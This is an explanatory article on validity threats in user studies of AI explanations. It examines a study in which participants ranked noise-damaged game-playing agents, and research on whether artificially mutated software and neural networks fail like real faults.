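# Threats to validity in user studies of AI explanations: injected errors, single tasks and uncontrolled participant behaviour

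## What user studies of AI explanations measure, and what can make them misleading

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to show people how or why an AI system produced an output. The explanation is the information a person sees, such as a picture with the influential regions highlighted, a table of the scores a game-playing program gave each possible move, or a sentence of text. To test whether an explanation helps people, researchers can run a user study, in which they give the explanation to people and measure what those people can then do.

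Most explainability papers include no user study. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences, and found that about 11% claimed to include one. A language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claims. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%. That check was small and pooled all the questions, so the true share could differ by some percentage points. The sample also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The same procedure gave shares of about 19% for CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference, and about 20% for ACL 2025, a language processing conference. The share across explainability research as a whole is therefore probably somewhat higher than 11%.

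Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure with a different method in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user feedback" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those reported a study with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254. The search misses any paper that doesn't use one of the listed phrases in its title or abstract, so 0.7% is best taken as a minimum. Of the 128 studies, 13 did not state how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. With so few studies, a flaw in one of them can go uncorrected for a long time.

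### An ordinary study from start to finish

A typical study needs a model, an explanation, a comparison group, a task and a score. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues studied 124 participants who had no training in AI. The model was an agent, a program that chooses one action after another, and it played a simple strategy game. One group of participants saw saliency maps, pictures that mark the parts of the input with the most influence on the agent's choice. A second group saw another type of explanation, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. The researchers then compared the groups' mental models, the participants' ideas of how the agent works.

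In the study behind *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), participants first completed consent forms, a screening task and a questionnaire about themselves. They then did a warm-up task that prepared them to think about how usable and transparent an agent's suggestions are. After that, the researchers assigned each person to a condition, gave the instructions for that condition's explanation and started the main scenarios.

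The result is often a difference between two averages. If people with an explanation answer 70% of the questions correctly and people without it answer 60%, the estimated effect of the explanation is 10 percentage points. Random assignment lets researchers attribute this difference to the explanation, because it spreads skill and motivation roughly evenly across the groups. Small details of the procedure can still change the estimate. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the explainable-AI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) therefore recommended that researchers report their participants, instructions, tasks, measures and control conditions as fully as experimental psychologists do.

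### Four kinds of validity

A threat to validity is a feature of a study that could make its conclusion wrong or limit it to the conditions tested. Researchers classify these threats by the part of the conclusion they affect.

Internal validity concerns whether what the researchers varied caused the difference they measured. *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which participants who had explanations and followed a set review procedure found more faults in an AI system than participants who had only the explanations. If researchers gave one group both and the other group neither, they could not tell how much of the gain came from the explanations.

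A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is meant to measure. Suh and colleagues found papers whose only evaluation was to ask people, yes or no, whether they thought the output was explainable. The answers only show people's opinions, and a person can find an explanation clear and still be wrong about how the system behaves.

External validity concerns whether a result holds for other people, tasks, systems and settings. Many of the studies in the same survey recruited college students, although the tools were meant for pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts. An explanation that helps a student new to the problem may not help an experienced doctor, or vice versa.

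Ecological validity, one part of external validity, is the degree to which a study's materials and conditions resemble those of real use. In the experiment reported in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024), participants' pay did not depend on how well they did, and a bad agent going into service would not have hurt their reputations. Someone choosing a system for an employer has more reason to look closely. Results obtained under such artificial conditions may still hold outside the laboratory, but this remains uncertain until someone repeats the test under more realistic conditions.

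The fullest recent guidance is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which gives 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Under its principle of external validity, researchers should treat a single study as evidence about one version of a system, one task and one group of people. They should state the population, task, organisational setting and AI system for which they expect the finding to hold, and what further evidence a wider claim would need. The threats it lists include short, well-defined tasks that hardly resemble professional work, test interfaces free of distraction and time pressure, and online participants who are more comfortable with technology than the workforce they represent.

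It also gives a sentence pattern for claims. For an invented explanation study, a claim following this pattern might read, "Among 60 students predicting the moves of one agent in one board game, access to move scores raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over a one-hour session, compared with no explanation, and any claim about other users or systems requires more evidence." This is much narrower than "move scores help people understand AI".

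The guidelines concern trials in which one group has AI and the other does not, whereas in explanation studies both groups usually have the AI and only the explanation differs. Nobody has yet shown that researchers who follow the framework produce better studies, as stated in its limitations section, but its basic distinctions are much older and do not depend on such a test. Its most useful point here is that strength in one kind of validity cannot make up for weakness in another, so a well-randomised experiment with a badly chosen measure yields "a credible answer to the wrong question".

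### Three threats, as questions

Explanations are supposed to help people notice when an AI system is wrong, so a study often needs a system with faults. Researchers may create these faults, called injected errors, by altering the system, its data or its explanation. The results then apply to real systems only to the extent that people notice injected errors and real ones in the same way. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (Park, Dillmann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on studies in which a hidden person plays the part of the AI. Researchers had difficulty imitating machine-learning errors realistically, and the imitation affected their evaluation of the user experience.

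Errors are random if nothing about a case allows a person to predict them, and systematic if they recur on a recognisable kind of case. Suppose an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, is wrong on one picture in ten. If the errors are random, a user can learn only that the classifier is right nine times in ten. If they occur on pictures taken at night, the user can learn to distrust the classifier on those pictures, and an explanation may reveal why it gets them wrong. Real systems often make systematic errors, for example because their training data contains too few examples of one type.

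An injected error can come from a random-number generator without being random in this sense. If researchers replace a certain share of a system's outputs with wrong ones, chosen at random each time, the same board position may receive a good move one time and a bad one the next. Researchers can instead add noise to a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. They replace a weight *w* with *w* + *ε*, where *ε* is a random number drawn only once. The altered network gives the same output for the same input, so any error on a given position comes back whenever that position does. Similar positions will often share the error, because networks tend to produce similar outputs for similar inputs.

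Dodge and colleagues used the second procedure to make the agents that their participants ranked. Each agent picks its moves at random, with high-scoring moves much more likely, so two games between the same pair can differ even though the scores for any given position do not. Errors that repeat are still not necessarily systematic, because the positions on which a noisy network fails may have nothing in common that a person could name. Only a test with that network can show whether they do.

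Results from studies that use different tasks are hard to compare. Researchers have asked participants to predict an AI's next output, find its faults, rank several systems and rate their own trust. Five correct predictions cannot be measured on the same scale as five discovered faults. When two studies with different tasks disagree, the explanations may differ in quality, or the tasks may require different abilities. Relying on one task is also a problem within a single study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of measuring programming ability with one coding task, which cannot represent all of that ability. The problem is more serious with a proxy task, a simplified activity, such as predicting the AI's output, that replaces the decision the AI is meant to support.

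Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to measure whether explanations improve performance on a specific task with real stakeholders. They advise against a single universal benchmark because the details vary so much between domains. Their approach would improve construct validity, but it would make scores from studies of loan officers, radiologists and software developers even harder to compare, unless some of the studies also included a shared task.

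Participants may not receive the treatment that researchers assign to their group, which in these studies is usually an explanation. Researchers control what appears on the screen, but a participant may ignore it. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, some groups had several explanations at once, and the researchers could not guarantee that each person used, understood or even looked at them. Two people in the same group may then, in effect, have had quite different treatments.

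Suppose that an explanation adds 10 points to the score of everyone who reads it and nothing to the score of anyone who does not. If 40% of the group read it, the group's average rises by only 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being offered the explanation. Dividing 4 by 0.4 recovers the 10 points, the complier-average causal effect, which is the effect on people who read the explanation when offered it. This division is valid only if the comparison group had no access to the explanation and the offer itself did not affect people who ignored it.

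Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. It would be a mistake to conclude from the 4-point result that the explanation is weak, because most people never read it. The 2026 trial guidelines recommend making the first number the main result and the second a check, and using activity logs or screen recordings to establish who used what. This is harder for explanations than for most treatments, because a log can show that a chart was open for 30 seconds but not whether the participant took anything from it.

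### Why researchers accept these threats

Researchers have good reasons for the choices that lead to all three threats. Injecting an error, for example, lets them mark participants' answers against a known fault. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real system, so when a participant reports one, researchers may be unable to tell whether it is a real fault or a false alarm. Dodge and colleagues make a related case for altering agents in a controlled way, because researchers who can manipulate the property that participants have to judge can measure cleanly whether an explanation exposes the manipulation.

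Using one task saves participants' time, since every further task needs its own instructions and practice. Adding tasks also threatens validity, because participants can carry what they learn from one task into the next. This could happen in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, where participants ranked and compared agents as well as predicting their moves. The researchers randomised the task order so that this learning wouldn't always favour the same task, though participants could still learn from one task to the next.

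Letting participants behave freely shows how people work. Dodge and colleagues wanted to know which explanations their participants would rely on and how they would divide their limited time among the agents. They couldn't have observed either if a script had told everyone what to open and when. Users outside the laboratory seldom have such a script, so leaving participants free can improve ecological validity, even though it makes the treatment uneven.

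Park and colleagues faced a similar conflict in four laboratory studies of generative AI, which produces text or images, and describe it as a trade-off between fidelity and control. Researchers commonly prepare the AI's outputs in advance so that every participant sees the same material, but participants then don't encounter the variation that real users have to cope with. Researchers can test how much such a compromise affects their findings. They can show people injected and naturally occurring faults with the same explanation, give the same people several tasks, or compare a group that follows a fixed procedure with one that works freely.

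## Ranking six game-playing agents, five of them damaged: the study that names all three threats

In March 2022 Dodge and colleagues presented their ranking study at a conference on intelligent user interfaces. Ten people watched six agents play a board game, looked at explanations of the agents' moves and ranked the agents from best to worst, which the researchers call the Ranking Task. They had in mind people such as a car buyer who can't afford the best self-driving model, or a developer for whom the leading system costs too much to run. These people need to know which system comes second or third, and they often have to decide before much performance data exists.

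Near the end of the paper, the researchers list its weaknesses, including artificial errors that may not resemble real ones, a single task, and participants who each had a different experience. They also published every participant's ranking errors, viewing times and choice of games, so readers can work out how much these weaknesses matter.

### The game and the six agents

The game is a larger version of tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 9-by-4 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. Many similar studies use StarCraft, a war game, but a match lasts 15 to 60 minutes and takes experience to follow. All ten participants already knew tic-tac-toe, and this version's games were short enough for them to watch several agents.

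The researchers first trained a base agent. Its neural network receives the board and estimates, for each of the 36 squares, the chances that a move there will lead to a win, a loss or a draw. The score of a move is

score = P(win) − P(loss),

which runs from −1 to 1. After 125,000 training games the agent won 98.2% of its games against a player that picks squares at random. It was still far from perfect play, but the researchers only needed scores accurate enough for sensible explanations.

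They then made weaker copies of the base network, called mutant agents, by adding noise to the weights in one of its six layers (the successive stages of its calculation). The noise came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10. Six layers and four noise levels gave 24 mutants. The researchers chose five whose playing strengths were well spread out and added the undamaged base agent to make six.

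To find the true order, the researchers had every pair of agents play 1,000 games, so each agent played 5,000. The agents are numbered below in that order. Participants knew the agents only by colours, which the researchers assigned at random. The last two columns of the table summarise the participants' rankings.

| Agent | Noise | Wins in 5,000 games | Win rate against a random player | Participants who placed it correctly | Average rank given |
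|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4,470 | 98.2% | 7 of 10 | 1.5 |
| 2 | SD 0.1, layer 2 | 3,811 | 94.2% | 5 of 10 | 2.0 |
| 3 | SD 0.1, layer 3 | 2,712 | 92.9% | 3 of 10 | 3.2 |
| 4 | SD 1, layer 5 | 2,017 | 73.0% | 3 of 10 | 4.3 |
| 5 | SD 1, layer 4 | 1,474 | 81.4% | 4 of 10 | 4.3 |
| 6 | SD 1, layer 1 | 503 | 48.0% | 7 of 10 | 5.7 |

The damage depends on which layer receives the noise as well as on how much is added. An agent with noise of SD 1 in its fifth layer still beat the random player in 73% of games, but an agent with the same amount in its first layer was no better than the random player.

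### What participants saw and did

The study compared three explanations that showed the same move scores in different layouts. Scores Through-Time had a column for each of the agent's decisions, in which vertical position showed the score of each of the 36 squares and the chosen move was in the agent's colour. Scores On-the-Board showed how each square's score had changed during the game, using a small chart at that square's position on the board. Scores Best-to-Worst sorted the scores at each decision from highest to lowest. Only one layout fitted on the screen at a time.

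The participants were 20 to 68 years old and came from fields including art, finance, engineering and computer science. They had two hours for the task. Each person chose two agents and thought aloud while stepping through a game between them. After the game, they filled in a form adapted from After-Action Review for AI, a set procedure for reviewing what an agent did and why, and rated both agents' expertise from 1 to 5. They could then watch another game, with the same agents or different ones, or revise their ranking.

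Participants chose which explanations to open and for how long. If someone had not tried one of the three, the researcher asked them to do so between games, but they could decline. P03 (participants were labelled P01 to P10) refused to use Scores On-the-Board because they had decided during the tutorial that it was too busy. The researchers also made small changes to the software during the study, such as adding a slider for rewinding games, so not everyone had exactly the same tools.

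### The scores

The researchers scored each ranking by its total loss. They took the distance between the rank that a participant gave an agent and its true rank, and added up the six distances:

L = |r₁ − 1| + |r₂ − 2| + … + |r₆ − 6|,

where r₁ is the rank given to agent 1, and so on. A perfect ranking has a loss of 0 and a completely reversed one has a loss of 18.

If someone orders the agents at random, agent 1 is equally likely to get any of the six ranks, so its expected distance from first place is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)/6 = 15/6. The same calculation gives 11/6 for agent 2 and 9/6 for agent 3, and the lower three agents have the same values in reverse order. The expected total distance is 2 × 35/6 = 35/3, or about 11.7.

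The ten participants had an average loss of 4.0. Ten people guessing would average less than 9.5 in only about one in forty such studies, so the participants clearly knew something about the agents. P04 and P09 ranked all six agents correctly. P10 did worst, with a loss of 8 and every agent in the wrong place.

The average of 4.0 corrects an error in the published table. The table's printed totals add up to 38, but the arrows marking each participant's errors, one for each rank, add up to 40 because P05 has six arrows beside a printed total of 4. The subgroup averages elsewhere in the paper also require a total of 40, so the arrows are almost certainly right.

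Dodge and colleagues treat the average loss as a measure of explanation resolution, an idea borrowed from microscopy. A microscope's resolution is the shortest distance at which an observer can tell two points apart. By analogy, a high-resolution explanation lets people distinguish agents of nearly equal strength, while a low-resolution one only lets them tell a strong agent from a weak one. The results fit this idea, since people placed the best and worst agents correctly far more often than agents 3 and 4. Some of that pattern would appear regardless of resolution, because people can misplace a middle agent in either direction, but the best agent only downward and the worst only upward.

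Average loss measures the resolution of an explanation only if people used the explanation to tell the agents apart. Every participant in this study had explanations but could also see who won, so someone could have produced a good ranking by counting wins.

The evidence on this point is mixed. P09 said they ranked agent 3 above agent 4 because agent 3's decisions made sense in the graphs. The four people who watched the most games had the best rankings as a group, but they wrote little about the explanations, and only one of them wrote anything that the researchers classed as interpreting an explanation. When asked what in the explanation had helped, they often declined to answer or wrote "Nothing", on average three times each, although they had moved the mouse over the charts and seemed to look at them.

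### How firm is the true order?

A ranking loss means little if the true order is itself in doubt. Agent 3 beat agent 4 in only 526 of their 1,000 games, which puts it 0.026 above an even split. The standard error of a win rate near one half, the typical size of its chance variation, is 0.5/√n after n games. A common convention treats a lead as convincing when it reaches 1.645 standard errors, because an agent with no real advantage would get that far ahead only 5% of the time. The expected lead reaches this level when

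0.026 = 1.645 × 0.5/√n, so n = (0.8225/0.026)² ≈ 1,000 games.

Even then, about half of all such series would fall short. The degrees of freedom in one of the paper's statistical tests imply that the ten participants watched 111 games in total, spread over all the pairs, so nobody could have learned from direct matches which of these two agents was better.

Agent 3 ranks higher than agent 4 because of its games against the other agents. Against agent 5, agent 3 won 913 of 1,000 games and agent 4 won 592, a difference so large that nine games each would meet the same standard. But against agent 6, agent 4 did better, with 858 wins to agent 3's 778. The games a participant chose to watch therefore affected how much they could learn about agents 3 and 4, and which of the two looked better.

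The order of agents 4 and 5 depends on the criterion. Agent 5 beat the random player in 81.4% of 1,000 games and agent 4 in 73.0%, too large a gap to be chance. Agent 5 also beat agent 6 more often, in 909 games (calculated by subtraction from the published totals). Agent 4 ranks higher almost entirely because it won 474 games against agent 3, compared with agent 5's 87, and won 592 of 1,000 games against agent 5. The instructions were to rank the agents from best to worst, which does not settle which criterion to use.

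Half of the participants put agent 5 above agent 4. If that were the true order, the average loss would rise only from 4.0 to 4.2, but nobody would have a perfect ranking. The study's finding that people ranked well overall therefore holds under either order, but individual participants' scores depend on how quality is measured.

### What free choice costs

Participants chose among the three explanations in very different ways. P04 had Scores Through-Time on screen for 98% of the session and P06 had Scores Best-to-Worst for 85%, while P09 divided the time fairly evenly among all three. Five people stayed with one explanation for at least ten minutes before moving to another. P01 and P06 often switched rapidly back and forth.

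The participants also chose games differently. P04 and P10 looked for the strongest agent first and then tested others against it. P01, P03 and P05 spread their games fairly evenly over the agents. P06 ran several games in parallel, two decisions at a time, with the same opponent and the same player starting, and switched between agents 357 times. This method came closest to a controlled experiment and helped P06 discard the mistaken belief that a steep Best-to-Worst curve meant a good agent, but P06's loss was 4, the same as the average.

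Participants also kept different kinds of records. P09 drew diagrams of which agents had played each other and used them to find gaps. P08 listed only the winners and later thought agent 6 had not played yet, although it had played in three of the seven games P08 had seen.

To demonstrate how to calculate explanation resolution, the researchers grouped participants by the explanations they had chosen. A participant was counted in an explanation's group if they had used it at least half as often as their favourite. The four people in the Scores Through-Time group had the lowest average loss, 3.5. One of them, P04, had a loss of 0 and watched 34 games, far more than anyone else. Without P04, the group's average loss is about 4.7, which is worse than the average for the whole study.

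The sorting is also fragile. If the stated rule were applied to time on the screen, four of the ten participants would change groups. P09 would then be the only person counted as using all three explanations, and this group of one would rank first with a loss of 0. These results support the researchers' warning that the calculation was strictly for demonstration.

The number of games participants watched seems to have mattered at least as much as the explanation. The four people who watched many games and spent little time on each had an average ranking loss of 2.0, compared with 5.6 for the five who watched fewer games more closely. P04 and P10 followed the same strategy for choosing opponents but had ranking losses of 0 and 8 respectively. P10 saw agent 1 in only one game, which it happened to lose to agent 3, and placed it well below its true rank. P04 saw agent 1 lose to agent 6, which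 won only 25 of their 1,000 tournament games, but also saw agent 1 beat agent 6 in four other games.

Nobody can use these data to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the number of games watched. People who like watching many games may also prefer the chart that takes the least effort to read. Scores Through-Time may also save time and let people watch more games. The extra games would then be part of its benefit, and comparing people who watched the same number would hide some of it. Randomly assigning explanations would remove the first possibility, and fixing the time per game would show how well each explanation works when it cannot save time.

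The doctoral dissertation *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* (Dodge, 2022) describes a follow-up with both controls. The software gave each of 87 people one of eight combinations of the three explanations, from none to all three, and held the time per game constant. Participants then ranked four agents, a task where guessing gives an expected loss of 5. The group with both Scores Through-Time and Scores On-the-Board did best, with an average loss of 3.60. The group without explanations came third, with 3.82, and the group with Scores Through-Time alone came fourth, with 4.36.

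These differences are too small to rank the explanations. With about eleven people in a group, chance typically moves a group's average by about 0.6. The agents were also very close in strength, and the top two split their 1,000 direct games 499 to 501. In the follow-up, Scores Through-Time had no obvious advantage once people could not choose it, and people did about as well from watching the games alone. However, they disliked having only the games to watch and rated that condition lowest of the eight.

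### One task and no common scale

The researchers invented the ranking task to avoid problems with two simpler ones. In an earlier experiment by Anderson and colleagues, participants predicted an agent's next move, and the results were very noisy. One likely cause is that participants had little chance of naming the exact move when many were possible. Asking which of two agents is better avoids this problem, but guessers are right half the time, so a study needs many answers to detect a difference. Six agents can be ranked in 720 orders, so a guesser is unlikely to get the whole order right, and the loss measures how far off a wrong answer is.

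Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that they could have compared their findings with other studies if participants had also done an established task or used established explanations. They preferred to watch people concentrate on the new material for a long time. This was a reasonable choice with ten participants and a two-hour limit, but it means the average loss of 4.0 can be compared only with guessing.

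Even a second study with the same task does not solve this. The first ten participants made about a third of the errors expected from guessing, and the 87 in the follow-up made about 85%. The explanations were the same, so the difference probably comes mostly from the agents, which were harder to tell apart the second time. The loss measured with one set of agents is therefore weak evidence of how finely an explanation would let people distinguish the agents in another set.

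As a second measure, participants also rated expertise after each game. The researchers observed that the average ratings followed the true order better than the final rankings did, and asked whether ratings might be a better way to obtain a ranking. However, they compared ratings averaged over all participants with the accuracy of individual rankings, and averaging cancels many individual mistakes. The average final ranks in the table above also follow the true order, apart from a tie between agents 4 and 5. A fair comparison would derive a ranking from each person's own ratings and calculate its loss.

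### Random damage and a recognisable fault

The remaining threat comes from how the mutants were made. Dodge and colleagues state that this method is not ecologically valid, because mutants may represent random errors well but perhaps not the systematic errors typical of machine learning. They chose it because it gave them control and needed little computing. It works on almost any neural network without new training, and the whole project ran on two or three ordinary desktop computers for several days. The idea comes from mutation testing, in which programmers plant small faults in software to see whether their tests catch them.

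Dodge's dissertation reports that the choice followed a trial of four methods on small test agents. Saving copies of a network at different stages of training was rated "Fair", and training agents against different opponents was rated "Good", although one of those agents took 86 hours to train. Poisoning, which gave the agent false information about certain squares or interfered with its use of them, was rated "Bad", partly because false pieces on up to five squares barely changed how often the agent won. Mutation was rated "Excellent" because more noise generally did more damage and the method required no further training.

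These verdicts are based mainly on how well each method controls an agent's strength, and hardly at all on how closely the faults resemble real ones. Dodge notes that mutation is the least ecologically valid of the four. A person can discover and describe the fault in a poisoned agent that never uses a particular square, whereas a noisy network's errors may follow no pattern.

One participant, P01, did report that Scores On-the-Board had revealed "consistent mis-scoring of obvious defensive moves" by agent 3, a mutant with noise in its third layer. If P01 was right, agent 3 repeatedly undervalued the squares it needed to block, so at least one mutant had the kind of systematic fault that the researchers feared mutants would lack.

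However, the noise may not have caused it. To train the base agent, the program took each available move, played ten games to the end from there with both sides moving at random, and used the shares of wins, losses and draws as the values for the network to learn. Suppose a move leaves the opponent one winning square among 20 free ones. A random opponent takes that square on the next turn only one time in 20, so the move looks fairly safe in training, but a competent opponent would take it at once. Dodge gives this as the reason the base agent does not defend very well.

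Agent 3 may have inherited this weakness. P01 also remarked that agent 1, which had no added noise, seemed to defend better on diagonals than on horizontal lines, so the undamaged agent's defence also looked flawed. If all six agents share the flaw, it is realistic, since ordinary training produced it, but it does little to help people tell the agents apart. The differences between the agents would still come mainly from the noise.

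Researchers could decide between these explanations by collecting positions in which the opponent threatens to win on the next move and comparing the scores that agents 1 and 3 give to the blocking square. Low scores from both would point to the training, and low scores from agent 3 alone would point to the noise. The test should also check whether the pattern exists, because P01's remark is one person's impression after about six games.

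Dodge and colleagues proposed a broader check for future work. Researchers would give people the same explanations with two sets of agents, one of mutants and one of agents taken from different stages or settings of training, and test whether the explanations expose the differences equally well in both. The gaps in strength between agents would need to be similar in both sets, or one set would be harder to rank regardless of its errors. Researchers would have to select agents to match these gaps, because agents do not improve steadily during training. In Dodge's trial, the sixth of ten saved copies won 150 of its 1,000 games, while the first won 300. Early copies also mostly represent agents that have not learned enough, so the second set should include fully trained agents with faults in their training data or method, such as the random games that weakened the base agent's defence.

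## Do artificially damaged neural networks fail like networks with real faults?

Dodge and colleagues took their method of damaging agents from software engineering, where researchers have long studied whether artificial faults can replace real ones. In 2025 a group at the University of Göttingen studied the same question for neural networks. Both lines of research compared artificial and real faults directly, which the ranking study did not do, but neither involved explanations.

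### Mutation testing in ordinary software

Mutation testing measures how good software tests are, where a test is a short program that runs a piece of software and checks the result. A tool makes many copies of the software, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a deleted statement or a "less than" in place of a "greater than". The rules for making these changes are called mutation operators. The tests detect, or "kill", a mutant if at least one of them passes on the original and fails on the mutant. Programmers can use the surviving mutants to see what the tests miss.

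The method depends on two assumptions from the 1970s. According to the competent programmer hypothesis, programmers write nearly correct code, so a small change to correct code resembles a real mistake. According to the coupling effect, tests that detect simple faults also detect most complex ones. *A New Perspective on the Competent Programmer Hypothesis* points out that earlier studies contradict each other on the first assumption. The second matters more for testing, because if tests written for mutants also expose real faults, it makes little difference whether the mutants resemble those faults.

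Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared the tests with and without a test that exposed it. They counted the fault as coupled to mutants if adding that test also detected more mutants, which was true of 73% of the faults.

Part of that figure comes from code coverage, the share of the program that the tests run. A new test that runs more code usually detects more mutants for that reason alone. Of the 258 added tests that ran no additional code, 59% still detected more mutants, compared with 94% of the added tests that ran more code.

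Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, found a similar share at Google. Of 1,502 high-priority bugs, 70% were coupled to a mutant, meaning that the tests added with the fix detected at least one mutant that the old tests had missed. The researchers inspected 50 of the remaining bugs and found no obvious mutation operator for 23 of them, including subtle configuration errors and mistakes in higher-level specifications. Mutants can reveal a badly implemented algorithm, but not the choice of the wrong algorithm. Laurent, Gaffney and Ventresque (2022), in *Re-visiting the coupling between mutants and real faults with Defects4J 2.0*, repeated the test on a larger collection of Java faults. They also found that coupling mostly holds, but that capturing every fault would require more operators.

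Researchers disagree about a related claim, that tests which detect more mutants also detect more real faults. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, attribute this correlation to confounding by other properties of the tests. For example, a larger set of tests would tend to detect more mutants and more real faults. Faults that people plant by hand may be a worse substitute than mutants, since Andrews (2005) found that they seemed harder to detect than real ones. This may be a problem for the studies described later, in which researchers plant faults for participants to find.

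### Measuring whether two networks fail alike

A neural network learns its behaviour from data, under the control of a training program. Researchers can therefore introduce a fault before training, by altering the data or the program and retraining the network, or after training, by altering the finished network. Software engineers call the resulting networks pre-training and post-training mutants. Dodge and colleagues added noise to trained weights, so their agents were post-training mutants.

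Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared both types with 86 real faults from four public collections. The 19 faults from CleanML were in training data and included missing values and duplicate entries. The other 67, from DeepFD, DeepLocalize and defect4ML, were in training programs, such as an unsuitable learning rate (how much the weights change at each training step). Each fault came with a repaired version. The researchers made mutants of this version and checked whether they failed on the same test inputs as the faulty one.

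The pre-training mutants came from DeepCrime, a tool whose 24 operators imitate faults its developers found in programmers' online posts and expert interviews. For instance, some operators relabel part of the training data or shorten the training. The post-training mutants came from eight operators in another tool, DeepMutation++. These operators change weights, neurons or whole layers.

Training involves chance, so two networks trained in the same way can fail on different inputs. Ahmed and colleagues therefore trained each original, faulty and pre-training mutant network five times and calculated a killing probability for every test input. For a mutant or faulty network *X* with *n* trained copies, this is

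KP_X(t) = (number of copies that get input t wrong when the paired original gets it right) / n.

If the originals classify a picture correctly and three of five mutant copies do not, the killing probability of that picture is 0.6.

The researchers then compared the killing probabilities of a mutant *M* and a real fault *F* over all test inputs in two ways:

coupling strength = Σ min(KP_M(t), KP_F(t)) / Σ KP_M(t)

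intersection over union = Σ min(KP_M(t), KP_F(t)) / Σ max(KP_M(t), KP_F(t))

Coupling strength is the share of the mutant's failures that the real fault also produces. Intersection over union (IoU) is the share of failures from either network that occur in both. Both measures range from 0 to 1. The table shows an invented example with five test inputs.

| Test input | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller value | Larger value |
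|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| E | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

The coupling strength is 1.4/2.0 = 0.70, and the IoU is 1.4/3.6 ≈ 0.39. The faulty network shares most of the mutant's failures, but the mutant handles inputs D and E correctly, so it misses much of the real fault's effect.

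A mild mutant can have a high coupling strength even if it reproduces little of the real fault's behaviour. Suppose another mutant fails only on input A, and only in one copy out of five. Its coupling strength is 0.2/0.2 = 1, the maximum, but its IoU is only 0.2/3.0 ≈ 0.07. IoU is more relevant for a user study because participants should see faults that resemble real ones as a whole.

### Which mutants came closest to real faults

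Pre-training mutants were more realistic by both measures. For each fault, Ahmed and colleagues took the median score for each type of mutant, then compared these medians across the 86 faults. They tested post-training mutants made either by applying each operator's default setting five times or by increasing the share of weights or neurons affected from 1% to 100%.

Their effect size is the rank-biserial correlation *r*, which comes from ranking the differences between two types of mutant by size. It is the share of the rank total that favours one type minus the share that favours the other. For example, an *r* of 0.758 means about 88% of the rank total favours pre-training mutants and 12% favours post-training mutants.

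| Comparison | r for coupling strength | r for IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training against post-training, default setting | 0.758 | 0.845 |
| Pre-training against post-training, increasing settings | 0.467 | 0.623 |
| The two post-training settings against each other | 0.140 | 0.241 |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but those in the last row are not. Pre-training mutants had the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median IoU for 64. These counts are slightly inflated because the researchers counted every tie as a win for pre-training mutants, apparently including at least four faults for which all the medians were zero.

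A large *r* shows that one type of mutant scores consistently higher, but the difference can still be small. The medians for individual operators give a better idea of its size. The best pre-training operators had a median coupling strength of about 0.60. One of them removed the validation data, which developers hold back to monitor training, and another changed the batch size, the number of examples a network processes before each update of its weights. The best post-training operator, which blocks a neuron's output, had a median of about 0.50.

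Median IoU ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25 for pre-training operators and stayed below 0.20 for post-training ones. Even with the best operator, the artificially damaged network and the network with the real fault typically had only about a quarter of their combined failures in common. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that every pre-training operator had a higher IoU than the post-training ones, but their figures overlap. Changing a network's starting weights before training gave a median of about 0.15, while reversing the sign of a neuron's activation after training gave 0.17 or 0.18.

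Gaussian Fuzzing, which adds normally distributed noise to a selected share of the weights, is the operator closest to the noise in the ranking study. It was one of five post-training operators whose coupling strength was comparable to that of the weakest pre-training operators, and it did much better than removing, adding or duplicating a layer. It was not among the top three post-training operators for IoU in either setting. DeepMutation++ discards mutants that fall below a quality threshold, so these results provide little evidence about networks as badly damaged as the weakest agent in the ranking study.

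The two tools also differ in design, so the study cannot show that the timing of a fault makes it realistic. DeepCrime's operators imitate reported faults, and many of the real faults in the comparison were of the types they imitate. At least 33 of the 86 involved an activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's total input into its output, and DeepCrime has three operators that change it. Researchers could separate the effects of timing and design by adding pre-training operators that are not modelled on real faults.

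Almost any two weakened networks would also fail on some of the same inputs, because inputs that the original network only just classifies correctly are likely to fail first, whatever the damage. An IoU of 0.15 may therefore reflect difficult inputs more than any resemblance between the faults.

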